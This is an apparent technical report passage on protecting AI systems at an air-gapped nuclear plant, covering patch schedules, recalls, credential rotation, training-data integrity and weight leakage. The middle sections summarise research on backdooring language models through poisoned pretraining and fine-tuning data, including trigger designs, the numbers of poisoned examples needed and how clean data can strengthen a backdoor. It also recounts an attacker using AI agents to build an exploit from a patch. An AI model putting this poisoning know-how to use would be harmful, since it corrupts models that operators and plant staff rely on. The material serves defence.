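AI doesn't explain most of the fall since 2018, because the average had already dropped below zero in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long attacks by themselves. In *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's breach investigators, Kutscher (2026) attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures, and does not consider 2025 the year when breaches directly resulted from AI. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that the security firm VulnCheck tracked 16.5 per cent more exploits in 2025, partly because of AI-generated code, but that much of this code did not work.

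The evidence from 2026 is stronger. PaperCut, a maker of print management software, published a security advisory on 27 August. Four days later an attacker downloaded the versions from before and after the patch, and used AI agents to compare them and develop an attack. According to GreyNoise's *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF*, the attacker went from an empty workspace to control of a real victim's server in 3 hours and 55 minutes. The campaign compromised at least 440 installations at 395 identified organisations. The attacker gained full control of the wider network at only 12 of those organisations, and a web firewall blocked at least one attempt.

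One campaign can't show how much time AI saves, because nobody ran the same attack without it. But on 16 November Google's researchers described another multi-agent system that was also set up to compare code from before and after patches. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* notes that Google did not show that all of this system's exploits worked. Together, the two cases make it likely that AI now shortens the time from a published patch to a working exploit, but they don't show that it has shortened the average time for all flaws.

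The staging area is connected to the internet, so it has to keep up with this pace. Inside the plant, a few hours' delay hardly matters. By the time a monthly disc arrives, staff should assume that someone has a working exploit for every serious flaw it fixes. Until then, the internal servers are protected because an exploit still has to reach them.

### The dispute over patching isolated systems

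Some operators rarely patch isolated systems. They argue that an air gap puts most flaws out of an attacker's reach, while every patch requires another transfer across the gap and could be malicious or break something. IAEA guidance partly supports this argument. It says that immediate installation may not be possible because changes to safety systems require resource-intensive procedures, and it tells operators to assess whether their update mechanisms could give an attacker a way in.

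Other operators reply that hostile files and insiders still reach isolated systems, where unpatched flaws let them do more damage. The IAEA also supports this view, warning that delaying a patch leaves the system at risk and allowing operators to postpone one only if effective protection is in place. El-Khatib and Madani add that if one vendor in a nuclear plant patches quickly while another waits for certification, parts of the system stay exposed.

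Very short patching deadlines can overwhelm staff and make them worse at choosing what to fix first. Tod Beardsley, who used to lead CISA's response to vulnerabilities, says in *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching* (Smith, 2026) that agencies did better with slightly longer deadlines. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has told organisations to prepare for a surge of simultaneous patches as AI finds more flaws, which may make the problem worse.

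Patching rarely is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker can exploit only over a network connection the plant doesn't have. It is much riskier for a flaw in software that opens documents, loads models or runs containers, because hostile files can reach that software on an ordinary disc. The arguments about certification apply mainly to safety systems. The assistant and the fault detector control nothing, so the plant can patch them without the procedures it needs for reactor protection.

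### How many crossings a year

A simple calculation shows how the two risks trade off. Suppose the plant makes n evenly spaced crossings a year to bring in patches. A fix that appears at a random time waits between zero and 365/n days for the next crossing, or 365/(2n) days on average. Handling takes another d days, so the flaw stays open for

365/(2n) + d days

Let q be the chance that a crossing itself brings in something that compromises the plant. Let v be the number of serious flaws a year multiplied by the daily chance that an attacker uses any one of them here. The expected number of compromises a year is then

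nq + v(365/(2n) + d)

More crossings increase the first term and reduce the second. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives q = 365v/(2n²), so the total is lowest at

n = √(365v/(2q))

The inputs below are invented, because nobody has published measurements for such a plant. Take q = 0.001, or one bad crossing in a thousand. Assume 20 serious flaws a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of being exploited here, which gives v = 0.0002. Let d = 10 days: a week's wait before accepting a new release, plus three days for testing and transfer. The best n is then √36.5, or about 6.

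| Crossings a year | Risk from crossings | Risk from open flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| 12 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 52 | 0.052 | 0.003 | 0.055 |

With these inputs, crossing once a year or once a week is much worse than crossing every two months. The exact number matters less, since anything from 4 to 12 crossings a year gives a total between 0.014 and 0.017. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. If v were four times as high, the best number of crossings would only double, to 12.

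The example plant already brings in a disc every month with documents, revocation lists and a newly signed release, so adding patches creates no extra crossing, although the patches could still be malicious. Its monthly schedule is therefore sensible even though the formula gives six. Flaws at the plant would stay open for about 25 days on average. By comparison, The Costa Rica News reports that organisations studied for the 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* took a median of 43 days to finish installing patches, up from 32.

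The calculation treats all flaws alike, but a few are far more dangerous than the rest and may justify an emergency crossing. With six routine crossings a year, an emergency crossing patches a flaw an average of 30 days sooner and adds a risk of 0.001. The crossing is worth making if the daily chance of an attack through that flaw is above 0.001/30, or about 1 in 30,000. The average flaw in the example, at 1 in 100,000, does not justify an extra crossing, but one that is ten times as dangerous does. If emergency patches removed three-quarters of v, the best number of routine crossings would fall from six to three.

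**Correlated risks.** The formula adds the risks as if they were independent. But a hostile file on a disc may need an open flaw to do any harm, so leaving servers unpatched also makes each crossing more dangerous. An attacker who is already inside can also combine several open flaws. Both effects favour patching more often. If a compromised supplier keeps issuing bad releases for months, that favours patching less often, because the plant could accept a bad release at each crossing.

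Whether more frequent crossings add risk also depends on what q represents. If the danger comes mainly from the packages, twelve small discs a year may be about as risky as one large disc with the same packages. If it comes mainly from handling media, each additional disc adds risk. The plant should record the cause of every rejected disc so that after a few years it can replace the invented q with a better estimate.

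### A recall months after installation

A recall begins when staff learn that a component already inside the facility was malicious. Installing a clean version is not enough, because the old one may have changed other files or stolen passwords. The ABA Banking Journal quotes CISA as saying, "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor." For the most severe flaws, CISA's directive also requires agencies to check whether someone broke in before they patched, according to ExecutiveGov.

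The IAEA advises operators to make sure that suppliers have procedures for notifying them of supply chain incidents. Open-source projects have no contract with the plant that requires such notice, so the plant has to find their recalls through the daily matching in the staging area. When PyPI removes a bad package, the copy on the plant's internal mirror remains available to engineers until somebody deletes it.

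An attacker could also send a false recall to make the plant remove a good component or install a malicious replacement. Staff should confirm any recall by a second route, such as calling a phone number they already had. They can disconnect the affected server while they wait, because that is easy to reverse, but they should not install a replacement until they have confirmed the recall.

### Finding and isolating every copy

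The bill of materials shows where the component should be and which other component required it. Staff then have to search for copies that the bill doesn't list:

- running servers and the rehearsal copy
- container images, the internal mirror and the registry
- backups and saved virtual machines
- engineers' computers and maintenance laptops
- stored discs and the staging area

Searching for the package's hash finds only the original file, because the individual files have different hashes once an installer has unpacked a Python package. A Python wheel lists these hashes, so staff can extract the list in the staging area and bring it inside on a disc. They should run the search from a separate, clean system with the suspect disk attached as read-only, since malware with administrator rights can hide its own files.

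Staff should unplug the network cable of an affected server but leave it powered on at first, because some malware exists only in memory. Someone can then copy the memory and logs to a new drive and examine them on a machine that does no other work. Staff also have to block the compromised package on the mirror and registry immediately, or an engineer might install it again during the investigation.

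The IAEA notes that recovery has to replace the function of a compromised system, not necessarily the system itself. While the server is off, technicians can go back to searching the approved procedures by hand. If the fault detector is affected, operators still have their existing alarms, and the plant can add pump inspections to make up for the lost early warning.

### Deciding what it touched

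The investigation covers the whole period since the component arrived. Suppose a compromised library entered the plant on 3 March and the plant found out on 20 July, 139 days later. If the plant kept logs for only 90 days, they would start on 21 April and miss the first seven weeks, when the malware was most likely to have spread. Kutscher calls 90 days too short and describes malware that stayed hidden in networks for nearly 400 days. The plant should keep its logs for at least two years, on a separate server where the AI systems can add entries but not edit existing ones.

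The damage a compromised component could have done depends on the rights it had. A library in a container without special privileges could read the questions and documents given to the assistant and alter its answers. It could change files outside the container only by exploiting a flaw, and staff can check the patch record for a suitable one that was unpatched at the time. If the component ran as administrator, staff should treat every file and password on that server as compromised and trace every connection from the server to other machines.

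Three kinds of files need particular attention in an AI system:

- **Model weights.** Staff compare their hashes with the inspection record, using a clean machine. If these match, the malware didn't change the stored weights.
- **Search indexes.** The plant builds these itself, so no outside copy exists for comparison. Staff should rebuild them from the approved documents.
- **The fault detector.** If it was retrained on an affected server after 3 March, its new weights could be wrong even though their hash matches the plant's own record. Engineers should retrain it on a clean server, after checking that nobody altered the training data.

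Staff also have to find out whether any data left the plant. The malware could have written data to a drive or laptop that later went outside, or hidden it in a log for a supplier. The custody records show what left after 3 March. If the component also ran in the staging area, staff should assume that everything it could read there has reached the attacker.

### Rebuilding from known files

Deleting the malicious component leaves behind whatever else it installed, so staff should wipe each affected server and rebuild it. In the example, any backup made after 3 March may contain the malware. An earlier backup is safer, but staff should use it mainly to recover data. They should reinstall the software from the stored discs, whose hashes they can check against the inspection record.

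Cesarano and Monperrus warn that current AI systems can't be reverted to known working assemblies. The plant can still revert its own system if it has kept every part of each tested release. Staff rebuild from the last release that predates the bad component, taking the same precautions as when they roll back an update.

If the attacker had administrator rights, the firmware is also suspect. Staff can reinstall it from a stored copy, then compare a new attestation report from the graphics processor with reference values held inside the plant. For other components, such as the mainboard, staff may have no reliable way to check the firmware. In that case, replacing the server is safer than trusting it again.

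Attackers sometimes destroy backups to prevent recovery. Kutscher recommends keeping backup systems separate from the organisation's ordinary accounts and using storage that nobody can alter. Write-once discs in a locked store meet both conditions, although restoring the full model from them is slow.

### Replacing passwords and keys offline

Malware that steals credentials, as the LiteLLM release of March 2026 did, could give an insider or a second hostile file access to other servers in the plant. Staff should therefore replace every credential that the affected server held or used, working from a clean computer so that the malware can't read the new ones. The order matters:

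1. Check whether the key of the plant's internal certificate authority was exposed. If it was, create a new one and install its certificate on every machine by hand, comparing the fingerprint with a paper copy.
2. Replace the administrators' passwords and keys.
3. Issue new certificates and passwords for services such as the mirror, the registry and the search system.
4. Add the old certificates to the internal revocation list and distribute it to every server.
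5. End all open sessions, then reset the passwords of technicians who used the affected system.
6. Try an old password and an old certificate, and confirm that the system refuses both.

If the key that signs the plant's own releases was exposed, staff should replace it and sign the current release again. Exposure is unlikely as long as they keep that key on a separate device. Credentials for outside services belong to the staging area, where staff can change them online.

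No vendor can log in to help with any of this. Before an incident, the plant should store each system's installation discs, manuals, licence files and recovery instructions inside the air gap, with emergency passwords in sealed envelopes. A licence tied to one machine's identity may stop working after a hardware replacement, so the contract should include a spare licence that works offline. The IAEA tells system owners to keep recovery media and configuration records up to date and suggests practising the recovery plan regularly. A useful yearly exercise for the example plant would be to pick a library at random and have staff find every copy, rebuild one server without it and replace that server's credentials, using only what is already inside.

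## Collecting training data

Updates and patches arrive as files that outside suppliers have made and, ideally, signed. Training data can change a model just as much, but it accumulates from thousands of readings and notes that nobody signs. At the example plant, the fault detector is trained on site with data gathered there. Staff sometimes bring in outside data, such as a pump manufacturer's records of failing bearings. Data may also leave the plant, because the contractor who trains the assistant's adapter needs examples of the plant's vocabulary.

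| Flow | Where the trust boundary lies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside data, training inside | Where readings and notes enter the training set | A false record teaches the detector to ignore a fault |
| Outside data, training inside | In the staging area, and again where staff merge the data with the plant's own | Planted or unsuitable records change the model |
| Inside data, training outside | At the exit, and again when the trained model comes back | Secrets leak out, and the contractor's mistakes or tampering come in |

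### From a pump to the training set

Spirito and colleagues list the sensor database, the instrument data, the process that queries the database and the classifier as targets. The example plant has more steps than these, and different people control each one.

| Step | Who can change the data | What record would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor measures a pump bearing's temperature | The technician who calibrates it, or anyone who can reach it | Calibration certificate, seal number, room access log |
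| The control system converts the signal to degrees | Control engineers, who set the scale | Log of changes to settings |
| A database stores one value a minute | Database administrators | Hash of each day's raw file |
| A one-way link copies the file to the AI server | The link's administrators | Matching hashes at both ends |
| A script selects and cleans the readings | The detector's engineers | Script version and a list of dropped records |
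| A technician notes that the pump is healthy | The technician | Name and time on the work order |
| A planner edits or closes the work order | Planners and supervisors | Edit history that keeps the old text |
| An engineer turns the note into a label | The engineer | The label, its author and the work order number |

Notes used to label sensor readings should be trusted less than the readings themselves. A note such as "pump 12 OK" doesn't specify a period, so the engineer has to choose a start and an end. If the engineer applies it to the previous week, at 1,440 readings a day, that one line marks 10,080 readings from each of the pump's sensors as normal. An attacker could hide a failing bearing more easily by writing that line than by falsifying the readings.

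The database administrators could alter old readings and then recompute the hashes. To prevent this, staff can chain the hashes, so that each day's hash also covers the previous one:

today's hash = SHA-256(today's file + yesterday's hash)

Changing a reading from March then also changes every hash after it. Two people should copy the latest hash onto paper each month and lock it away. *AI Data Security*, guidance that CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in several countries published in May 2025, recommends a similar record of where data came from, in which people can add entries but can't change old ones.

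The chain seals only what reached the database. If a technician calibrated the sensor wrongly, it seals the wrong temperature.

### Data from outside

A manufacturer's fault records are useful because a well-run plant has few failures of its own to learn from. The records pass through the staging area like any other delivery, but staff also have to check whether they suit this plant. A pump in a hotter building has a different normal temperature, and a file in Fahrenheit can pass every hash check even if the plant uses Celsius. Staff should label outside records with their source so that they can compare a model trained with those records to one trained without them.

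Some public datasets are lists of web addresses from which the user downloads the items. An attacker can buy an expired address and put something else there, so two users of the same list get different data. The 2025 guidance therefore advises those who compile datasets to attach a hash to each item. The plant should refuse any list without hashes.

### Models that learn from their own output

The detector's alarms influence what technicians inspect and write down, and their notes influence the next detector. This feedback loop can go wrong in two opposite ways.

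First, regular retraining can hide a slow fault. Suppose a sensor drifts upwards by 1 °C a year, and the detector raises an alarm when a reading differs from its prediction by more than 3 °C. Without retraining, the detector would raise the alarm after about three years. If staff retrain it every January on the previous year's readings, its predictions follow the drift. The training data is centred on the middle of the previous year, so the gap is only about 1.5 °C by the end of December. After ten years, the sensor is wrong by 10 °C and the detector has never raised an alarm.

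Second, the detector can become too sensitive. Suppose staff set the alarm threshold so that 1 per cent of normal readings exceed it, and leave every flagged reading out of the next training set without checking whether it was a real fault. The second detector then learns from the lowest 99 per cent of differences and flags the top 1 per cent of those. Its threshold falls to the point that 0.99 × 0.99 = 98 per cent of normal readings stay below. By the fifth detector the figure is

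0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

so nearly 5 per cent of normal readings raise an alarm, and operators will start to ignore them.

To break both loops, staff need evidence that doesn't depend on the detector, so they should rely on an inspection or a fresh calibration rather than the lack of an alarm. They should also inspect a few randomly chosen pumps that the detector classifies as healthy.

The maintenance assistant's answers can also feed back into it. Technicians paste them into work orders, which later enter the document collection and perhaps the training examples for the next adapter. A wrong pressure from the assistant can then reappear under a work order number, which makes it look like a person's measurement. The plant should make the assistant mark the text it generates, and keep marked text out of both the collection and the training examples. Corrections from technicians are more valuable, but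 a technician can be wrong or malicious, so the owner of the relevant document should approve each one.

### The 250-document experiment

Until recently, researchers usually measured poisoning as a share of the training data. If an attacker needed to control 0.1 per cent, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because they learn from the most text.

In October 2025 a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into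 the training data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was harmless, intended only to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

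The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training in models of every size, although the largest was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

The result matters to the example plant mainly because it concerns the publisher of the assistant's base model. A publisher that collects text from the web can't rely on the size of the collection to dilute a few hundred bad pages. But the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the plant's model has 70 billion. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

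It is also easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, but harder to teach it to run an attacker's command. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model do this when a rare string appeared in its input. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a model with 4 billion parameters ran the command on only 1.4 per cent of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Still, the backdoor survived all the clean training that turned the model into an agent.

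### How many examples poison a fine-tuned model

The figure of 250 doesn't apply to fine-tuning, where a contractor adapts a finished model with far fewer examples. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs in Security Automation* calls this stage arguably the more accessible one to attack, because it relies on small, curated datasets. A few people may write all the examples for the contractor's adapter.

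Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning. They taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the attack work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number needed varied from 20 to 90 over the range of learning rates they tried. The learning rate controls how much each example changes the weights.

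*SilentCall* (2026) reports that it took many more poisoned examples to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden commands to other software. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. In both experiments the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed differed more than tenfold. The plant therefore can't set a safe number of bad examples.

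Bowen et al., in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from less exposure to poisoned data. The plant's model is within that range, so its size does not protect it.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Testing each new batch of examples by training on it alone is a natural precaution, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows how it can fail.

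Researchers told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

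They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model learns how strongly to show a trait from two features, the task and the trigger:

trait = a × task + b × trigger

Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so any weights a (for the task) and b (for the trigger) that add up to 1 fit equally well. The model tends to put the weight on the task, so the trigger has little effect on a new prompt with a different task. Clean examples have the task without the trigger or the trait, so they force a towards 0 and b towards 1, and the trigger then works on any task.

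This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that extra clean data made little difference. Extra data probably added little because their sets already contrasted harmful requests with and without the trigger. When they trained a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, they included an equal number without it, each followed by a refusal. Clarke and colleagues began with no such contrasting examples.

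The contractor should therefore test a new batch together with the data it will join. Staff should also compare how the adapter behaves when trained with and without each contributor's examples. A test can still miss the trigger, as with backdoors in acquired models.

### Why a sensor model is different

A fault detector doesn't read documents, so the figure of 250 documents has no direct equivalent. There is also much less research on such models. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that earlier work on poisoning them mostly concerned detectors that keep learning while they run. That work doesn't fully cover the example plant, which retrains once a year from a stored set of "normal" records.

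The closest experiment is one that Clarke and colleagues ran on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network then misread 9.8 per cent of other digits with a patch as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures without patches, that share rose to 60.5 per cent. Small size evidently doesn't protect a model, but the result may not carry over to a detector that predicts temperatures, because this network sorts pictures.

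For the plant's detector, the share of poisoned records in the training set can matter more than their number. Suppose engineers set the threshold τ so that 0.1 per cent of the year's training records exceed it. A year has 525,600 minutes, so 0.1 per cent is 526 minutes, or under nine hours. If more than nine hours of records from a failing pump enter the set as normal, and all of them show large errors, those records alone fill the top 0.1 per cent. The threshold rises to the level of the fault, and the detector stops flagging it. If the engineers trained on ten years of data, the attacker would need about 88 hours of such records.

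El-Khatib and Madani point out that such poisoning lasts, unlike a single false reading. It can also happen without an attacker, since one careless "pump OK" after a bad week would be enough.

### Which defences help, and by how much

**Limits on each source.** The plant could limit how many examples one person contributes. If 30 technicians write 100 adapter examples each, any one of them could supply the 50 to 90 malicious examples that worked in the German experiment. A limit of 15 would stay below the lowest count in that experiment, but 3,000 examples would then need 200 authors. Most plants can't set a limit low enough to rely on, but one is still worth having because it forces an attacker to recruit colleagues or use their accounts.

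**Duplicate sensors.** Suppose two sensors measure the same bearing, and each has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The difference between them has a standard deviation of

0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71 °C

If staff investigate differences between the two sensors of more than four standard deviations, or 2.8 °C, chance alone will cause an alarm about once every 11 days at one reading a minute. Comparing hourly averages is better because, if the errors are independent, averaging 60 readings divides the standard deviation by √60 and lowers the limit to about 0.37 °C. The check fails if one technician calibrates both sensors with the same faulty instrument, so different people should calibrate them with different equipment.

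**Physical consistency.** Readings of different kinds also have to agree. The heat that cooling water carries away is

heat = flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Water flowing at 50 kilograms a second, with a specific heat of 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, absorbs 2,090 kilowatts of heat when it warms by 10 °C. The equipment heating it should give up about the same amount. If someone makes the outlet sensor read 2 °C low, the calculated heat falls by 20 per cent, to 1,672 kilowatts. Staff will notice if the instruments normally agree within 5 per cent. To avoid detection, the attacker has to alter several readings consistently.

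**Held-out clean data.** Engineers should keep a set of records that they never train on, including normal running confirmed by inspection and faults confirmed by repair. If they set τ from the normal records in this set, nine hours of bad training data can't raise it directly. Testing each new detector on the same old records would also reveal the ten-year drift. But the set becomes outdated when the plant replaces equipment such as a pump, so engineers have to add confirmed records from the new equipment and check them as carefully as the originals.

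These checks should not delete data just because it looks unusual. Eggers and Sample stress that training data must cover the possible range of inputs. A detector trained on data that includes no start-up or heatwave will raise alarms during both.

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues placed poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and found that 100,000 clean examples afterwards nearly eliminated the attack. Clean data mixed with the poison, however, can strengthen a backdoor. They also weakened the German backdoor substantially with only 50 to 100 examples, but these paired German questions with English answers, so a defender would have to know the hidden behaviour to write them.

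### How weights reveal their training data

When data leaves a facility for training, secrets can leak through the data itself and later through the trained weights. El-Khatib and Madani warn that a nuclear plant's model could reveal load profiles, work routines or equipment wear patterns.

In membership inference, an attacker already has a candidate record and wants to know whether the model learned from it. Models usually make smaller errors on records they have seen. Suppose a test for small errors picks out 80 per cent of training records and 10 per cent of others. If half of the attacker's candidates come from the training set, a positive result is right

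0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 89 per cent

of the time. If only one candidate in 100 does, the figure is about 7 per cent. The attack is therefore weak for blind guessing but strong for an insider or former contractor who can narrow the candidates down.

Extraction goes further, because the attacker doesn't need a candidate record to test. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 contained text from the training data, including names and contact details. GPT-2 was small by today's standards and its training data was public, so the plant can't use this result to estimate how much an adapter would reveal. The result does show that training doesn't reliably turn records into harmless statistics.

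Differential privacy limits the leak by adding random noise during training. Its main parameter, ε, bounds how far the model can raise the odds that a given record was in the training set. In its strict form,

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

With differential privacy at ε = 1, an attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the training data can't become more than about 73 per cent confident that it was. The added noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare events, which are the ones a fault detector needs to catch. The guarantee also covers each record separately, so a fact that appears in 500 work orders gets much less protection.

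The plant should therefore handle trained weights as it handles the most sensitive record used to train them. This applies to copies, backups and failed disks, and to a 168-megabyte adapter, which is easier to carry out unnoticed than the documents used to train it. The 2025 guidance similarly says that an AI system's outputs should generally have the same classification as its inputs.

Training on one secret report can make a whole model secret, because there is no way to limit access to information in the weights by user. Staff can avoid this by keeping secret documents out of training and leaving them in the assistant's document collection, where the software can check each user's permission before it retrieves a passage.

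It is safest for the contractor to train the adapter on a server inside the plant. If that isn't possible, staff should write a glossary of equipment names and a few hundred invented questions, and two people should read them all before they are released to the contractor. The contractor shouldn't receive real work orders. In either case, the adapter needs the usual inspection before anyone installs it.

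### What three weapons laboratories exchanged

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories wanted one language model trained on all their data, but they can't easily share that data. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes their federated learning pilot. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends out only the weights. Software averages the three sets of weights and returns the result for the next round of training. The laboratories named the prototype Chandler and covered the weight transfers with a memorandum of understanding.

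*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes training Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. To compare federated with ordinary training, the team divided about 2 billion tokens of public scientific papers among the laboratories. For the 8-billion-parameter model, eight federated rounds took 28 hours, while training on all the papers in one place took 45 hours. The federated run of the largest model was still unfinished. The team also assembled a second dataset from the laboratories' own records, with about 150 million tokens at Sandia.

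Weights can leak data during this exchange as well as afterwards. Take a one-layer model that predicts a temperature from two other readings, z₁ and z₂:

x̂ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + c

If training on one record gives an error e, one training step changes w₁ in proportion to e × z₁, w₂ in proportion to e × z₂, and c in proportion to e. Anyone who sees the three changes can divide the first two by the third to get z₁ and z₂ exactly. For example, changes of 1.2, 1.8 and 2 give z₁ = 0.6 and z₂ = 0.9.

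Such a division doesn't work for a large model, which mixes thousands of records over many steps. But *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker can reconstruct pictures and text from the updates of deeper networks when each update covers only a few records. A full round at a laboratory covers far more records, which makes reconstruction much harder, though it hasn't been proven impossible.

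Averaging does not fully hide each laboratory's weights. If the three laboratories count equally, Los Alamos can multiply the average by three and subtract its own weights to get the sum of the other two laboratories' weights. With only two participants, each can recover the other's weights exactly by doubling the average and subtracting its own. The server that computes the average receives each laboratory's weights separately.

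A participant can also harm the shared model. If the model averages three participants' changes equally, one of them can triple its own change to shift the average by the full amount it wants. The others can inspect only the weights it sends, not the data behind them.

Neither the laboratory's article nor Carlson's slides report a test for leakage. Sandia Lab News says that researchers will continue working to make sure the model doesn't memorise the shared data. The pilot shows that federated training works across three sites, but not that the weights are safe to give to someone who isn't allowed to see the data. The project's aim is itself a reason for some caution, because weights that carry enough of a laboratory's knowledge to be useful to the others must also carry some information from its data.

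The method would also suit the example plant badly. The laboratories' computers exchanged weights over network connections, but the plant can move only one disc a month in each direction. Eight rounds would take most of a year, and every round would send weights trained on plant data out across the air gap.

### The yearly retraining of the fault detector

Each January the engineers retrain the detector on the previous year's data. The plant has 200 sensors that record one value a minute, or about 105 million readings a year. Nobody can check them all, so the approvals mostly cover decisions that each affect many readings.

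| Approval | Who gives it | What they check | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data | An instrument engineer | The hash chain against the paper copy, and every sensor's calibration | A hash differs, or a calibration is out of date |
| 2. Exclusions and labels | A maintenance engineer who wrote none of them | 100 random labels, and every label that covers more than a week | A label has no inspection or repair behind it |
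| 3. Training | The detector's owner | Two runs with fixed settings on identical machines | The two sets of weights have different hashes |
| 4. Testing | An engineer from outside the team | Old and new detectors on the held-out records | The new one misses a fault that the old one caught |
| 5. Release | Two people who did not train it | The first four approvals and the hash of the weights | Any approval is missing |

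The random sample of 100 labels at the second approval is good at finding widespread carelessness. If 3 per cent of all the labels are wrong, the sample will include at least one wrong label about 95 per cent of the time. It would include a single planted label among 2,000 only 5 per cent of the time, so the engineer also reads every label that covers more than a week.

Suppose this year's raw data passes. The engineers exclude a 30-day outage and two days when duplicate sensors disagreed, leaving 479,520 minutes of data. The two training runs match. On 40 confirmed faults from earlier years, the new detector catches 38 and the old one 37. But the new detector misses a bearing fault that the old one caught, so the release stops at the fourth approval.

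The engineers then trace the label records for that type of pump. Three work orders in October, each a week apart, list pump 12 as healthy, so each label covered exactly one week and did not get the full check. Nobody had opened the pump. Its temperature rose throughout, and a technician replaced the bearing in November. The three labels cover 30,240 minutes, over 6 per cent of the training period. The engineers remove them and retrain the detector, which now catches the fault.

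They also have to change the rule that let the labels through, so that the maintenance engineer adds up consecutive labels for the same pump before deciding which ones to read. The technician who wrote the notes may only have copied the previous week's entry, but someone should ask them and check what else they labelled.

The new detector then runs alongside the old one for a month, and an engineer investigates every alarm that only one of them raises. Staff store the training set, labels, script and weights together under one release number. If they later learn that a calibration instrument was faulty, they can find every reading it affected and retrain without those readings.
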